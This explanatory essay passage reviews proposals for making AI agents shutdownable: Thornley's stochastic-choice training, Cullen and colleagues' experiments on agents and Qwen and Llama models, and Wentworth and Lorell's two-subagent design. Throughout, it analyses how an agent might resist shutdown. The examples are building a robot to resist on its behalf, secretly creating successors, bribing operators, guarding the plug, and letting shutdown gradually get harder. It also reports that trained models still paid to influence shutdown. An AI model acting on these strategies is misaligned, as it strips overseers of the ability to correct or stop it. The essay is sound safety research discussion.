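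Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the method on simple agents in gridworlds, small maps of squares. They first released their results in 2024. The agents collect coins and can delay shutdown by reaching a button. The usefulness score is the share of the available coins that an agent collects for each length, averaged according to how often it chooses that length. The neutrality score measures how randomly it chooses between lengths:

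Neutrality = −Σ P(l)·log₂P(l)

With two lengths, the neutrality score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. An agent that picks the long life 90% of the time scores about 0.47. If an agent chooses each length half the time, and collects every coin in its short lives but only half in its long ones, its neutrality is 1 and its usefulness is 0.75.

The agents learned to be useful and to choose randomly among trajectories of different lengths. However, the experiment tested only the random choice that training rewarded. Thornley's safety argument depends on a different claim, that such an agent will not accept a loss to change its chances of shutdown.

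In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction and extended the method to larger systems. They trained neural-network agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. In gridworlds new to the agents, the DReST agents were 11% more useful than ordinary agents with PPO and 18% more useful with A2C. Training agents to vary the lengths of their trajectories therefore did not make them less useful in this setting.

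They also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested whether the models would give something up to influence when shutdown occurs, a kind of choice that had not appeared in training.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

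This is the best evidence so far that the training generalises as Thornley hopes, since it changed choices that DReST had not directly rewarded. But a neutral agent should never give anything up to influence when it is shut down, and the trained models would still do so in roughly a quarter to a third of cases if they sampled their answers. Always taking the most likely answer would almost remove the problem on these prompts. Both models are small, and choosing between options in a prompt is much easier than running a long project with real opportunities to resist shutdown.

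### Whether the gaps hold up under planning

Wentworth and Lorell predict from their contract argument that a capable agent will complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan, so they give it no reason to complete its preferences. He adds that those preferences are already complete over the options the agent will face in use, because those options all have the same possible lengths. The gaps in its preferences matter in training, where they lead the agent to learn to ignore the probability of each length.

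This deals with sure losses, but the contract argument also concerns missed gains. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that manipulates the button without changing the overall chance of a press. For example, suppose a coin will decide which of two situations a paperclip maker faces:

- On heads, people will shut it down early with 1 paperclip, although it could have gone on to make 5.
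- On tails, it will carry on and make 5, although an early shutdown would have left it with 4.

If the agent arranges to block the button on heads and press it on tails, it still has a 50% chance of a short life. But it now makes 4 paperclips in a short life instead of 1, and still makes 5 in a long one. As with David and John's pizza contract, the agent can gain from controlling the button without preferring one length of life to another.

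Thornley discusses a similar problem under the name "managing the news". An agent has $2 and will soon see a coin land. On heads, it will have a long life and earn nothing more. On tails, it has an 80% chance of early shutdown, but will earn another $3 if it survives. Before the coin lands, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown for it on tails, which cuts that 80% to 20%. The table shows its average earnings for each length:

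| Choice | Short life | Long life | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Free robot | $2.00 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Robot that costs $1 | $1.00 | $2.33 | $3.33 |

The free robot doesn't change any of the possible results, but it makes the $5 result a larger share of the long lives. If the two lengths count equally, the agent will build the robot at any price below about 42 cents. Once the coin has landed, it will not pay anything to resist, whichever side came up. The independence axiom rules out this kind of reversal, which the couple choosing between Atlanta and Boston also faced. So Thornley's agent is not an ordinary expected utility maximiser, even where its preferences are complete.

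Thornley thinks the problem will be minor in practice because the agent has to use resources to bind itself in advance, and developers can increase the amount it needs. The agent will also choose the method that uses the fewest resources, which is unlikely to be hidden, so people can notice and shut the agent down. Both arguments depend on how many resources the agent needs to bind itself. Using a robot would take a lot, but a software agent might only need to schedule a short program.

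The agent might also treat its own survival as evidence that it is powerful. Suppose it expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists shutdown and survives, but only 3 if it survives without resisting. In the sum over lengths, resisting then scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so it resists. Thornley expects it to resist only feebly, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the feeble attempt raises its chance of a long life from 10% to only 10.01%.

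### Factories, copies and hidden successors

An agent can block its own shutdown unintentionally, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

Successor agents are a harder case, because an agent may build helpers simply to get more done, and those helpers might resist shutdown. Thornley notes that the easiest way for an agent to make a capable helper is to copy itself, and a copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make a helper that resists shutdown, the agent would have to change the copy's goals without damaging its abilities, and it would face its own alignment problem with the new agent. This argument is less reassuring if the agent's job is to train other AI systems.

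*Towards Shutdownable Agents* replies that neutral agents will not give anything up to create successors covertly, so people can notice the successors. But a commenter on *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley's 2024 post proposing incomplete preferences as a solution, had already argued that secrecy can help the agent's goal even if it does nothing to delay the agent's own shutdown, because people who know about a successor can fight it.

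Suppose an agent will end up with 10 paperclips if it builds a successor openly, whether its own life is short or long. If it builds the successor secretly, it loses one paperclip, but the successor makes five more because nobody interferes, for a total of 14. Secrecy yields more paperclips whether the agent's life is short or long, so a neutral agent chooses it. The reply in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers only secrecy meant solely to keep the agent itself running. To deal with secrecy that protects a successor, developers would need other safeguards, such as monitoring the agent or making it averse to deceiving people.

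### Two subagents and one button

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a 2024 post by Wentworth and Lorell, describes an AI whose parts disagree about shutdown. The AI should pursue one utility function until someone presses the shutdown button and another afterwards. It should also keep its options open, because an AI that cared only about the first function might build successors that resist shutdown, or commit itself in ways that make it hard to change course later.

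The AI in this design contains two subagents, one pursuing the task and the other pursuing shutdown. Each maximises its own expected utility, and both must agree on each action the AI takes. The task subagent chooses as if the shutdown button will stay unpressed whatever the AI does, and the shutdown subagent chooses as if the button is pressed whatever the AI does.

To build in these assumptions, Wentworth and Lorell use an operation from causal modelling, written do(), which sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts it off from its usual causes. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but moving the needle by hand gives us no reason to expect rain. Similarly, each subagent treats the button's state as set independently of the person who would normally press it, so it sees nothing to gain from bribing or tricking that person.

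Some illustrative scores show how the subagents might reach a decision, with a score of 10 for the shutdown subagent meaning that shutdown works perfectly:

| Action | Task subagent, assuming no press | Shutdown subagent, assuming a press |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 |
| Do the task | 5 | 10 |
| Bribe the operator, then do the task | 4 | 10 |
| Build a successor that ignores the button | 20 | 2 |

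If the AI waits by default whenever the subagents disagree, they can agree to do the task. The bribe loses a point and gains nothing, and the shutdown subagent vetoes the successor. The choice of default matters, as it did for the veto committee, because if the AI were already building the successor and carried on by default, the task subagent could veto stopping.

The subagents might also merge, as Soares predicts. A single maximiser that added their scores with equal weights would build the successor, because the total would be 22 instead of 15. The shutdown subagent would refuse that merger if waiting already guarantees it 10, the highest score it can get. If shutdown is only partly reliable, though, the subagent can gain from a deal. At a starting score of 5, it would accept a gamble with a 60% chance of perfect shutdown and a 40% chance of none, because the gamble is worth 6. The design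 therefore protects people best when shutdown already works well.

The do() operation also prevents the news management that is a problem for Thornley's agent. Under some earlier proposals, an AI could gain by setting up a mechanism that pressed the button whenever events went badly, so that the cases without a press would look better on average. According to the reply under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the proposed AI acts as though no mechanism could cause a press, so it has no reason to build one.

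The same reply concedes that the design probably inherits the usual problems of causal decision theory, which judges actions only by what they cause. These problems arise when someone can predict the AI's choices. For instance, someone might simulate the AI and its button, then act on the result. An AI that assumes only its real button is fixed could still care about the simulated one. The reply suggests having the AI make the same assumption about every simulated copy of the button.

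Assuming that the button will stay unpressed could also mislead the task subagent about what people will do. If an operator reaches for the button, the task subagent assumes that no press will register, and may expect the operator to pull the plug next. It would then want to guard the plug. The shutdown subagent will veto this only if its utility function covers shutdown by any means, not just a correct response to the button. That function would be hard to write because there are too many ways to resist shutdown to list, which is the same difficulty Thornley found with training an aversion to tampering.

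Thornley criticises designs that give an AI a false belief about shutdown, because the AI may discover the truth, or the error may spread to its other beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell's design can avoid both problems if the subagents use their assumption about the shutdown button only to choose actions, and the AI uses accurate beliefs about the button for everything else.

A strict shutdown subagent could also make the AI much less useful. Many valuable projects make an AI harder to switch off, for example because a hospital comes to depend on it. If the subagent objects to all of them, the AI will do little. If the subagent instead lets shutdown become slightly harder each time in exchange for something else it wants, these changes could add up until people can no longer switch the AI off safely.
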